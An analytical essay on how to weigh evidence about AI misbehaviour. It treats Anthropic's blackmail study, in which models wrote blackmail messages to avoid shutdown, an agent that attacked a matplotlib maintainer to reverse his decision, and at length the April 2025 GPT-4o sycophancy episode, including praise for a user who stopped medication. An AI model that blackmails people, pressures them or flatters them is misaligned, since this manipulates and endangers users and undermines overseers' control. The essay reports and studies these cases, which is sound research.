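Unlike that story, the blackmail study has stated denominators, a control version and public code. Summerfield and colleagues object that its scenario is contrived. Because the researchers blocked the other routes to the goal and put the model under strong pressure, the critics think the result "tells us relatively little" about the model's propensity to blackmail or how often this would happen in the real world. They add that a threatening story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Nobody would call a model dangerous for wavering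 between two desserts if it was told to recommend one but also learned that the other was better, though the conflict between instructions might be much the same as in a test about resisting shutdown.

The critics are right about frequency, and Anthropic itself says it doesn't expect such behaviour to be common. It presents the scenarios as a search for early warnings. The criticism doesn't refute the claim that models can behave this way, because they did produce the blackmail messages. It is harder to tell what those messages reveal about a model's aims.

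Defenders of contrived tests can reply that even rare conditions arise when enough people use a system. Anthropic thinks its exact scenarios are unlikely to occur, but argues that similar ones will become more common as companies deploy agents more widely. If, hypothetically, one session in 10 million led to a blackmail attempt, a service handling 10 million sessions a day would see about one attempt daily.

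Lynch and colleagues point to a somewhat similar real case. A volunteer who helped maintain matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which they describe as an attempt to make him reverse the decision. We can't tell from one incident how often agents do this, but it shows that an agent can put pressure on a real person outside a scenario written by researchers.

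The argument from scale depends on how often similar situations occur, which nobody knows. "Similar situations" could mean any case in which an agent's instructions conflict, which must be common, or only cases with an imminent shutdown, compromising information and no honest alternative, which may almost never happen. Anyone who relies on the argument should say which they mean and, ideally, look for such situations in records of real use.

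The other reply is that a severe failure matters even if it is rare. Summerfield and colleagues anticipate a strong version of this reply, which says the danger is so great that we should accept any kind of data as evidence of scheming. They reject it because they think interpreting evidence according to the stakes invites groupthink. They compare an isolated alarming result to a tennis player's wrong call that an opponent's serve was out. One bad call might be cheating or a mistake, and we can't judge which until we see whether it keeps happening.

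That seems right about what to believe, but less decisive about what to do. Precautions against a more severe failure are justified at a lower probability, even though severity doesn't make the failure more likely. A company that learns its email agent will blackmail someone once in 10 million sessions has good reason to fix the agent before selling it. If the agent instead gave undeserved praise that rarely, the company could reasonably leave it alone.

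## How widely the flattery was reproduced

There is good evidence, from scattered reports and OpenAI's own admission, that the April update flattered people who sent ordinary prompts. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often this happened, so "widely reproduced" means only that many different people reported it.

Each further report adds more evidence the more independent it is. A reproduction is independent if it repeats a finding without sharing the first report's prompt, settings or selection. Settings include the system prompt, saved memories and custom instructions (standing requests that users write for their own conversations). Selection is whatever process brought the report to our attention.

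Copying someone else's prompt is a good check of whether their report was genuine, but it shows little about how the model responds to other prompts. Suppose one model always flatters on the same 30 of every 100 ordinary prompts, and another on only 1. If a hundred people paste in a prompt that triggers flattery in both, all of them get flattery from either model. If each writes their own message instead, about 30 get flattery from the first model and about 1 from the second.

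### The famous screenshots

Willison's favourite example came from a Reddit user who posted that ChatGPT had called his "literal 'shit on a stick' business idea" genius and told him to put $30,000 into it. ChatGPT praised him for thinking through production, safety, marketing and positioning, so he had evidently written a developed pitch. Some enthusiasm was defensible because the product was a gag gift, which people do sell, but ChatGPT should not have encouraged him to risk $30,000.

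The user published his prompt, so anyone could have tried it while the update was live. Neither Willison nor VentureBeat (2025), which also covered the post, mentions anyone doing so. They also don't say whether he had custom instructions or saved memories, or whether he wanted advice or was joking.

A more alarming screenshot showed a user telling ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) traces the image to Reddit, citing the BBC. Del Valle reports in *New ChatGPT 'glazes too much,' says Sam Altman* that an editor at The Verge entered the same text and got a more measured reply.

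An editor copied the prompt and failed to reproduce the result. This is only weak evidence against the screenshot, because ChatGPT's replies are partly random. If the prompt produced such praise half the time, a single test would have a 50 per cent chance of missing it, so one restrained reply favours "almost never" over "half the time" by only about 2 to 1. The editor may also have had a different system prompt. Del Valle quotes a post that Altman wrote on 27 April, and OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, so the test may have come after the change. The Reddit user may also have had custom instructions, or sent earlier messages that the screenshot left out.

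A similar story has a fuller record. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, posted a link from the Reddit discussion to an entire shared conversation (the site frontpage has a copy of the thread). The user had stopped taking antipsychotic medication and heard what seemed to be the voice of God. ChatGPT called this "a really powerful and important moment" and gently suggested staying grounded. The user then asked why it hadn't told them to talk to their doctor first. Later, when the user described a dangerous plan, ChatGPT told them to stop and call 911.

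The commenter thought this proved the original example was "bullshit". Another objected that it had taken leading questions to get ChatGPT to that point. The conversation partly supports both. ChatGPT first treated a likely symptom of psychosis as sacred, but it didn't keep agreeing with whatever the user said.

The same few screenshots also appear in many articles, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. Live Science, the BBC and The Verge all described one medication screenshot. VentureBeat mentions that ChatGPT praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. If that was the same exchange, four outlets covered it, and the prompt was a test.

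The model's reply also depends on the earlier messages in a conversation, so anyone who copied only the last message would have been running a different test. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) quotes ChatGPT's enthusiastic reply to someone who felt like "god" and a "prophet". In another Hacker News thread on the front page, readers discussed a similar post, which claimed that the model had accepted the poster as a prophet "in less than 6 messages".

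### People who wanted an answer

Some of the best-known prompts were plainly attempts to provoke the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder wrote that they embraced hunger pangs and dizziness. They asked for "affirmations that celebrate this state", and ChatGPT wrote some. That is a serious failure, but because the user had asked for affirmation, it is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT flattered people who hadn't.

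Another user invented a dilemma in which he saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the cost of three cows and two cats. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* quotes ChatGPT telling the user that his choice was not "wrong", "just revealing". ChatGPT criticized the choice only weakly in this reply, but it hardly complimented him.

Less dramatic reports are better evidence of ordinary use. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes asking ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline. It called her material "amazing", "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer", and praised her "great instincts". She enjoyed the praise until she wondered whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate.

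Goldman wasn't copying a viral prompt, and she describes repeated praise, which is much harder to dismiss as a fluke than a single screenshot. Suppose she received 40 replies and four were gushing. If each reply independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of gushing, the chance of this happening to even one of 500 million users would be only about 0.5 per cent.

But the replies in one conversation aren't independent. Once a model has praised a user effusively, that praise is part of the text it reads before its next reply. Something in Goldman's account settings could also have affected every reply. Her experience is therefore strong evidence that the flattery wasn't an isolated accident, but weaker evidence against the possibility that a minority of users got it constantly. She doesn't say how many replies she received or give the exact dates, and readers can't judge whether the outline deserved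 the praise.

The same difficulty affects a report from the writer Tim Urban, whom Nolan quotes. Urban pasted the latest chapters of his manuscript into the model and said he now felt like Mark Twain. He is a professional author, so the chapters may have been good. He also called the model "Sycophantic GPT", so he already knew its reputation. Someone who has read that ChatGPT flatters everyone will notice compliments they would have ignored a month earlier.

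Other users' conversations seem to have been casual. Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users* (2025) collects viral posts from 26 and 27 April, including one in which ChatGPT told a user that he was "grilling on the surface of the sun". When another user pointed out the model's sycophancy, it praised his self-awareness. The replies have a similar tone even though the users' messages differed, although people tend to share the funniest ones.

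These users had different histories and settings, so one odd configuration is less likely to explain their reports. Some had used custom instructions to reduce the flattery. OpenAI wrote that saved memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence that they broadly increased it (quoted in Willison, 2025). Memory could therefore explain why some users saw more flattery than others, but it is a poor explanation for the complaints as a whole.

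It is less clear how many of the complaints concerned the April update itself. Know Your Meme notes that people had called GPT-4o overly agreeable before 25 April, and Al-Sibai writes that users had been complaining for weeks when Altman responded. Together, the reports are good evidence that GPT-4o was flattering people that month, but weaker evidence that the update started the flattery or made it much worse.

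### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI's admission fills much of that gap. OpenAI was comparing two versions of GPT-4o when it described the updated model as "noticeably more sycophantic". Users could make that comparison only from memory and old conversations, while OpenAI could run both versions and look at feedback from many more people. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in denying the fault, which makes its admission more credible.

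I give more weight to OpenAI's long account of how its own training and checks failed than to any number of further screenshots. A company might withdraw a product just to end bad publicity, but OpenAI could have done that by apologising for a change in tone, without publishing the account.

The admission partly depends on the complaints, which were among the things OpenAI was watching that weekend. It also includes no number, and OpenAI's pre-deployment checks had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, so we can't assume that "noticeably" describes a measured increase.

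Outsiders have only anecdotes about frequency. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Connor Leahy, a prominent advocate of AI safety, as saying that when the update arrived he began receiving at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" by email each day. His figure compares the days after the update with a normal day, but he called it purely anecdotal, and it depends on how many people chose to write to him. The same post discusses people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and its author would "love to know how often this actually happens".

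Counting complaints wouldn't give us the rate either. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* notes that lots of users seemed to like the flattery, and people rarely complain about compliments they enjoy. One Hacker News commenter enjoyed the update at first and lost trust in the model only after using it for a while. Complaints may therefore miss many cases of flattery, even though social media gave the most ridiculous ones far more attention.

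### Many users, one model

If a thousand people had each sent fresh prompts and published every reply, we would have learned a lot about the April update but little about language models in general. Their prompts and histories would have varied, but they would all have been using the same weights and, until late on Sunday, the same system prompt. Any fault in that one round of training would have affected them all.

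The users who reported flattery were all using the same model. A thousand varied prompts to that model are an excellent way to find out whether the April update flattered people. The same reports are limited as evidence that training on user feedback always produces flattery, or that every chatbot flatters people. To support those claims, we would need reports about different models, preferably from different companies, and the thousandth report from a ChatGPT user would add almost nothing.

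We can't tell from users' reports before Sunday night how much of the flattery came from the model's weights and how much from the old system prompt. To separate the two, someone would have had to run the same model on the same user prompts with different system prompts.

### Tests that followed the scandal

Several people outside OpenAI did start building tests, but none of the best-known ones provides a clear measurement of the withdrawn version.

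On 8 May, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, published *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025). He asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the problem had gone away. He was writing after the rollback, so the answer to the second question can't show how often the April update had flattered people.

The Glazing Score appeared on 30 April, just after the rollback. In *Introducing the Glazing Score*, Thacker says he and a friend wanted to measure whether a model validates irrational beliefs, mirrors paranoid thinking and avoids pushing back. One sample prompt begins with the claim that plants grow better when people talk to them, and asks whether tone matters. A model gets a worse score if it accepts the premise. This is a reasonable test of deference, but it doesn't show whether a model praises users excessively.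 Thacker's description doesn't identify a version of GPT-4o.

Syco-bench, by the developer Tim Duffy, has four tests of sycophancy, which check whether a model sides with the user against a friend in an argument, shifts its position towards the user's, prefers an idea because the user had it, and plays along with delusional statements. Scores on the four tests correlate only weakly across models. Either sycophancy consists of several fairly separate habits or some of the tests don't capture it well, and in both cases a single sycophancy score could hide a lot about how a model behaves.

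Duffy ran each model with and without the system prompt from its maker's web interface, the kind of comparison needed to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model's weights. If someone had done this for the April update, using both the old and the new system prompt, we would know how much OpenAI's Sunday night fix helped. But Syco-bench's description doesn't give the dates of the runs or indicate that they included the withdrawn version.

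### Does testing through the API show what users see?

Most researchers test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model without opening ChatGPT. This is quick and cheap, but ChatGPT adds its own system prompt and other layers, so its users may see different responses.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked this by holding similar conversations through the API and through ChatGPT. They wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania and pseudo-science, and had another AI model, Kimi K2, play the user for 20 turns. They ran each scenario both ways on GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5, making 56 conversations. Research assistants copied the messages across by hand for the ChatGPT conversations. Two assistants graded every reply for four bad behaviours, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions,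 and four good ones, such as pushing back.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. It referred the simulated user to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. For GPT-5, the difference in bad behaviour was smaller, and ChatGPT showed more of it. So no fixed correction would turn an API result into an estimate of what ChatGPT's users see.

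The samples are small, with only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. The two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours. The simulated user also responds to the model's last message, so a small early difference can grow over 20 turns. Kirgis and colleagues had to assume that both interfaces used the same underlying model, as OpenAI's documentation implied. Even so, the gap is large enough that we should be cautious about using API tests to determine what happened in ChatGPT.

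The API results also changed over time. Kirgis and colleagues compared their GPT-5 results from early October 2025 with an earlier benchmark's results from mid-August, both obtained with the same 14 openings. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good, while in October good behaviour predominated by a similar margin. The requested model name was the same both times. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two dates.

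None of these tests measured the April update, which OpenAI had rolled back months earlier. The openings were also deliberately troubling, so GPT-5's average of nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn in ChatGPT doesn't show how often it flatters someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. The researchers used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from influencing the next, so they couldn't study the effect of memory.

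### The version that nobody can retest

A later GPT-4o is a poor substitute for the one OpenAI withdrew, because a model can change this much under one name. OpenAI presumably still has the weights and could run both versions on the same prompts, but outsiders had only a few days to test the withdrawn version. The Hacker News commenter who shared the medication conversation later tried giving ChatGPT a custom instruction that the user is always right. He posted about this in a discussion of OpenAI's rollback announcement, so the older model probably answered him.

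Someone could have made a useful measurement with little work by choosing 200 ordinary prompts in advance, sending them from a new account on Saturday 26 April, and publishing all the replies. If the model flattered on about 30 per cent of such prompts, the estimated rate would have been accurate to within roughly six percentage points either way. Sending the same prompts again on Wednesday, after the rollback, would have let outsiders compare for themselves the April update with the version that OpenAI restored.

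## Whether half a billion users amount to a search

Outsiders had to rely on the replies that users chose to post out of everything ChatGPT wrote that week, because they had no such planned test. A sceptic can say that this was still a search, far bigger than any red team could run.

### Fifty screenshots a week

Suppose each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users sent just one prompt a week, which is surely too low. A reply so odd that it occurs once in ten million prompts would still occur 50 times a week and could produce 50 screenshots. Those users need not have been looking for a failure. Together, ChatGPT's users tried more prompts, and more varied ones, than professional testers ever could. They saved the strangest replies, and other people shared the strangest of those.

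If that is right, a failure found by an ordinary user may be no better as evidence than one found by a red team. It may be worse, because a careful red team can report how many attempts it made, while nobody counted the users' conversations in which nothing went wrong.

A handful of famous examples barely helps us tell a rare failure from one that is ten times as common. Suppose that GPT-4o endorsed a dangerous decision once in ten million replies before the April update and once in a million afterwards. At 500 million replies a week, that makes 50 cases in a week before the update and 500 in a week after it. A journalist who wants four examples can find them in either week.

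The objection also covers ordinary complaints. Suppose ChatGPT gushes in 1 per cent of its replies, independently each time, and each user sends 20 prompts a week. About one user in 1,000 will get three or more gushing replies in a given week. Among half a billion users, that is 500,000 people who could honestly say that ChatGPT keeps flattering them, and a small fraction of them could fill a forum with complaints over a weekend.

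At a rate of 30 per cent, about 96 per cent of users would get three or more gushing replies out of 20. If we had picked a neighbour in advance and she told us only that this had happened to her, her report would favour a rate of 30 per cent over 1 per cent by about 960 to 1. The same report from a stranger on Reddit is much weaker evidence, because some users would have posted one at either rate.

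### Before and after

The best reply to the sceptic is that the same people were using the same platforms a week earlier. Write the number of complaints as

C = N × r × s,

where N is the number of prompts, r is the share of replies that flatter, and s is the share of flattering replies that someone complains about in public. We don't know s, and it is probably tiny and skewed towards the ridiculous. But if it stays the same from one week to the next, it cancels when we divide one week's complaints by the other's. The number of prompts can't have changed much in a week either. A twentyfold rise in complaints would then mean a twentyfold rise in flattery.

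If complaints rose twentyfold but people also became five times as likely to complain about flattery, then flattery itself rose only fourfold. The before-and-after argument therefore depends on whether users' attention changed as well as the model.

One reason it might have changed is that people examine anything new. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, give some idea of how large this effect usually is. They collected 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots from October 2022 to December 2025 and used a language model to classify the mood of those that mentioned a single system. Of these, 38 per cent were negative and 20 per cent positive, so a forum full of complaints is not unusual.

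For OpenAI, the negative share also rose from 27 per cent in late 2022 to 46 per cent in late 2025. Because of this trend, a comparison of the year before an update with the year after it would tend to show more complaints, whatever the update did. Over one week, the trend adds only about a tenth of a percentage point, which is a good reason to keep the comparison short.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues also compared the periods before and after each model release, and found that the negative share for OpenAI fell by half a percentage point on average. Some releases went badly, including GPT-5, but OpenAI's new models don't usually draw complaints just for being new. That makes it harder to dismiss the April complaints as a routine reaction to change.

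Attention also rises once a story spreads. By Sunday 27 April, Altman had publicly agreed that the model was annoying, and people who posted after that knew what they were supposed to notice. Some prompts became popular to try for fun. Goedecke writes in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that GPT-4o always answered 130 or 135 when asked to estimate a user's IQ. If he is right, those answers are evidence of flattery, since most people's IQs are lower, but the hundredth person to post such a score adds almost no further evidence.

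When a problem draws wide attention, complaints about other things can be mistaken for reports of it. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) quotes Claire Vo, a chief product officer, who wrote on 27 April that "you really have to bully it to be critical". The article presents this as a complaint about GPT-4o, but her post, which it reproduces, is about GPT-4.1, a separate model.

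Complaints about other models could help separate the effect of the update from the effect of attention. Suppose complaints of flattery rose twentyfold for GPT-4o that weekend and fourfold for models that hadn't changed. The fourfold rise would be a rough measure of attention, leaving a fivefold rise to attribute to the update. The Reddit posts that Rahimzadeh and colleagues collected cover nine companies, so someone could attempt this comparison.

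### Complaints that came too early

Complaints began before the update rolled out on 24 April, which suggests that the update did not start the trouble. Entrepreneur reproduces an 18 April post in which Craig Weiss, a software engineer, called ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met" and said it would validate everything he said.

The press had noticed too. On 22 April, Crouse wrote in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (2025) that an update of 27 March had made the model too sycophantic. She added that members of OpenAI's model behaviour team had told The Verge in February that they wanted to get rid of "empty praise". Goedecke wrote during the scandal that people had been mocking the sycophancy of OpenAI's models for months.

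Altman's remark about "the last couple" of updates fits this. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) reports that he had identified the problem by the Friday, while the rollout was still under way, so it's very unlikely that he was reacting only to a version some users didn't have yet.

These early complaints help one part of the case and hurt another. Weiss can't have been imitating a scandal that hadn't happened, so copycat posting doesn't explain his complaint. But he can't have been complaining about the released April update either. (He could have been in OpenAI's A/B test of the new version, but there is no evidence that he was.)

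They also mean that the before-and-after comparison is between two degrees of flattery, since the model was already flattering in the week before the update. Complaints may not rise in proportion to flattery. Goedecke thinks the backlash came because the new version was "coming on too strong" for people who were used to AI, and he suspects that less obvious flattery would have passed without protest. If so, a modest increase in flattery could make many more replies obvious enough for people to laugh and take a screenshot, and complaints could rise twentyfold while flattery only doubled.

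So the sudden rise is decent evidence that the model got worse in late April, and poor evidence of how much worse.

### How drug regulators handle the same problem

Medicines regulators have long relied on this kind of evidence. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and the regulator has to judge whether the drug caused them. Most people who feel unwell never report it. When a drug is in the news, reports increase, partly because people start to blame it for symptoms they would otherwise have ignored. The regulator may also have only a rough idea of how many people took the drug, so it can't calculate a rate from the reports. Outsiders had the same problem with the April update, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many people used it.

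One way around the missing denominator is to compare shares. If 6 per cent of the reports about a new drug mention liver damage, and 2 per cent of the reports about other drugs do, the ratio is 3. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how many patients took each drug. For ChatGPT, the equivalent would be to compare the share of GPT-4o complaints that mention flattery with the same share for other chatbots or for an earlier month.

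This ratio corrects for a general surge of interest in ChatGPT, but not for a surge of interest in flattery. Similarly, news that a drug may cause liver damage brings in reports of liver damage in particular. A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate a drug, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the drug is.

Investigators also ask whether a symptom goes away when the patient stops taking the drug. The rollback took every user off the April update within about a day. A drop in complaints afterwards would be consistent with the model being at fault, but also with people losing interest once OpenAI had promised a fix.

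The order of the rollback could help separate the effect of the news from the effect of the model. Free users got the older version back before paying users did, so for some hours both groups were reading the same news while using different models. If new complaints came mainly from paying users, attention alone couldn't explain the difference. There may be too little data for this comparison, which needs posts that show the author's account type and when the reply appeared.

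### Three years of posts on Reddit

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) show what someone can learn by counting every post instead of looking at the famous ones. They collected 137,154 posts from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025, excluding deleted posts and those with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments. About 89,000 people wrote them, most posting only once.

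The researchers found 128 recurring features without deciding in advance what to look for. They used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each text by a few features out of a larger set it has learned. A language model then put the features into words. After the researchers dropped the generic and irrelevant ones, the language model labelled each post for the remaining 86.

They tracked each label's share of daily posts, averaged over 30 days. They fitted each series with a line whose slope could change only on the dates of twelve major releases, and counted a change as real only if it appeared in at least half of 100 random resamplings of the posts. Each post counts equally in these shares, however many people saw it, which removes much of the effect of amplification.

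Two kinds of post began to become more common when OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7 per cent in January 2023 to 3.0 per cent in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship started at 0.6 per cent and peaked at 3.8 per cent in April 2025.

Dai and colleagues then asked whether anyone could have noticed at the time. They built a monitor that checks each new day's posts for growth of more than 5 per cent over a topic's earlier level. Because daily checks create many chances for a false alarm, they used a test that keeps the probability of ever raising one below 10 per cent, however long the monitoring goes on. When they ran the monitor on the old posts, it raised its first alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before the April update.

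That date depends on some choices. A person had to pick therapy as a topic to watch, and when the researchers used the features learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, they got no alert.

The study is about emotional engagement, which differs from flattery because people can grow attached to a candid chatbot. Posts about attachment, naming ChatGPT and whether it is conscious all peaked in April 2025, but the April update was live for less than a week of that month. Dai and colleagues say that their fitted lines suit long trends better than brief surges, so we can't infer the update's effect from that peak.

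They also warn that a change in what people post reflects a change in what they find worth posting. Posts about programming fell from 5.0 to 1.6 per cent over the three years. People were probably still using ChatGPT to write code, but no longer found it remarkable or had moved to specialised forums to discuss it.

The same gap between posts and use appears with emotional topics. OpenAI's researchers classed 1.9 per cent of messages to ChatGPT as concerning companionship or social and emotional matters, yet at least 30.5 per cent of the posts complaining about GPT-5 in its first week involved emotional engagement. A rise in posts about therapy might therefore mean that more people were using ChatGPT for therapy, or that more of those who did wanted to post about it.

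An appendix to the paper gives a timeline of who knew what, which makes the October alert slightly less impressive as an early warning. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o already had a section on emotional reliance, and in March 2025 the company published a four-week experiment on the subject. So OpenAI had publicly named the risk before the alert would have gone off. Dai and colleagues can claim only that the posts showed the pattern growing before OpenAI publicly acknowledged that it was happening. They say they can't tell what the company knew internally.

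The appendix also helps show whether press coverage could have influenced what users reported. Some news outlets covered chatbots as therapists in late 2024. The earliest report of ChatGPT-induced psychosis that the researchers found came out in May 2025, after the rollback, and such stories then became common. People who complained on the last weekend of April had seen little of this coverage. Those who came forward with stories of delusion that summer had probably seen a good deal, so a rise in such stories after May is weaker evidence of a change in the model.

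### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested, using the hashtag #Keep4o on X. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with that hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One user called the model their partner in a creative business.

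These posts came from only 381 accounts, which averaged nearly four posts each. That is fewer than one account for every million weekly users ChatGPT had in April. Others protested without the hashtag or in other languages, but Lai warns that even the full set of posts may not reflect the views of people who went through the change and said nothing in public.

The complaints of April and August show why complainers can't be treated as a representative sample of users. Someone who read only the April posts would conclude that users strongly disliked GPT-4o's warmth, while someone who read only the August posts would conclude that they desperately wanted to keep it. The two groups don't flatly contradict each other, since the August protesters were defending a later version and many were angry mainly about losing the choice. But nobody could tell from either group what a typical user thought.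 Goedecke made the same point during the April scandal, when he wrote that developers on Twitter don't represent most of OpenAI's users.

A user's taste affects whether they complain about a gushing reply, but not what the reply said. The April complaints can therefore be good evidence of how GPT-4o behaved, even if they are useless for estimating how users overall felt about it.

### Which reports survive

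The most extreme reports are the least helpful in deciding whether the April update made such replies more common. With 500 million prompts a week, replies like the ones about medication and the toaster could have turned up under any version of GPT-4o. Each one, if genuine, proves that the model could write it, and praising someone for coming off medication would be serious even if it happened only once.

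Dull reports are better evidence that the behavior was common. CTV News quotes a member of the ChatGPT forum who asked why the chatbot was "being so ingratiating" and said it kept telling them things like "you're touching on things that most people never really fully grasp". That sentence is too ordinary to have been picked as the strangest thing a chatbot had ever written. The user also described getting such replies repeatedly, and if they occurred once in ten million prompts, hardly anyone would ever get two.

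We still can't tell from the dull reports whether a model gushes in 1 per cent of its replies or 30 per cent, since even at the lower rate half a million people would have grounds for such a complaint. To tell the difference, we need to know when the reports were written. A dull complaint from Friday or Saturday, by someone who had used ChatGPT for months and noticed a change, is better evidence than a dozen from the following Tuesday. Weiss's complaint would have been close to ideal if he had made it a week later. It is still good evidence that GPT-4o was flattering people in April, and a reason not to put all the blame on the update that OpenAI withdrew.

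## Why the tests before release did not show it

Craig Weiss complained about ChatGPT's flattery on 18 April, before the April update, so OpenAI's checks had probably already let some of it through. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes an earlier update from late March, which staff called GG. The New York Times article is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, HH, it went back to GG. The reporters count GG among the versions that Altman had called "too sycophant-y".

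If they are right, two flattering versions in a row had passed the company's checks.

### What a passed test is worth

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed it had the claim been false. She calls such a test severe. For example, a silent smoke alarm is good evidence that there is no fire, provided the battery works.

Mayo doesn't accept likelihood ratios as a full account of evidence, but here they lead to the same conclusion. Suppose 95 per cent of sound models and 95 per cent of flattering models pass a test. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence about whether a model flatters. If only 20 per cent of flattering models passed, the ratio would be nearly 5 to 1 in favour of the model being sound.

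Adding more tests of the first kind doesn't help. Lambert thinks OpenAI has hundreds of signals to look at before a release. But if each pass has a ratio of 1, a hundred passes still have a combined ratio of 1, however reassuring they look.

### Offline and safety evaluations

OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations "generally looked good", especially those testing behaviour, but it published no scores. These evaluations covered the model's personality as well as its mathematics and coding, but a personality test can measure whether a model is pleasant to talk to without measuring whether its praise is deserved. A flattering model might do well on such a test.

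No evaluation in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as mirroring (copying the user's manner or mood) and emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the process. The company could have drawn on existing tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) links to two public sets of test questions.

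Those public tests might not have caught the April update. Syco-bench's results suggested that a model may have one sycophantic habit without another, so a test of whether a model changes its political opinions to suit the user could easily miss a rise in praise for people's business ideas.

Georgetown Law also cites a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the rollout, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. More time for the existing tests would have made little difference to this failure. More staff might have finished the missing test sooner, but that is speculation.

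The safety evaluations were even less likely to reveal flattery, because they look mostly for misuse and flattery also occurs in harmless conversations, such as one about a vase. OpenAI did test answers about suicide and health, where approval of a bad decision might have shown up, but it hasn't published the results for this update. Its account doesn't indicate that it red-teamed the update, which it expected to be subtle.

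### The testers who noticed

The expert spot checks did produce a warning. OpenAI says some testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. It also says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in these checks.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had said that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

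The two accounts are hard to fully reconcile. The testers may have discussed sycophancy among themselves but left the word out of their formal report. The employees were also speaking months later, when everyone knew what the fault was called, and they may have remembered a vague unease as a precise diagnosis. But a company explaining its own mistake has a reason to describe the warnings as vague. In both accounts, people whose job was to judge the model's tone disliked it before release.

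The testers' unease deserved less weight if they had often felt it about models that turned out fine. Lambert writes that weird models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to pin down what is wrong with one. If testers complain about every version, their complaints are no more informative than a test that every version passes. OpenAI hasn't said how often the testers' worries proved unfounded.

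### An A/B test that favours flattery

OpenAI gave most weight to the A/B test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update, and the company chose a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety to try on some users. Four employees said that these users preferred the responses of one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

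Suppose an update that flatters has an 80 per cent chance of winning its A/B test, and one that doesn't has a 50 per cent chance. A win is then 1.6 times as likely if the update flatters. Someone who had put the chance of flattery at 20 per cent should now put it at about 29 per cent. So the good result, which OpenAI took as a reason to release the update, was also a modest reason to check it for flattery.

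A real improvement should win more than half its A/B tests, just as a flattering change would. If both win 80 per cent of the time, a win can't help us tell them apart. Testing more users wouldn't solve this, because it would only measure their preference more precisely.

Choosing between several candidates made the problem worse, because the company was unintentionally searching for the version that pleased people most. Suppose there are five versions, equally good in other respects, and one of them flatters. If flattery makes that version four times as likely to come top as any of the others, it will win half the time instead of a fifth.

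The comparison also started from a poor baseline, GG, the version people already had. Each of several updates could be slightly more flattering than the last and win its test, and none of those tests would show how far the model had drifted.

The A/B result could have been right about what users liked, despite the backlash. Suppose 1 user in 100 can't stand the flattery and the rest mildly enjoy it. In a test with 10,000 people, the 100 who hate it barely move the average. Among 500 million users, 5 million would hate it, more than enough to cause a scandal.

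### The decision to release

Some experts had misgivings about the update, but its scores were good, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. OpenAI released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the spot checks. Lambert is more sympathetic, since researchers are used to relying on measurements rather than gut feelings, but he quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right."

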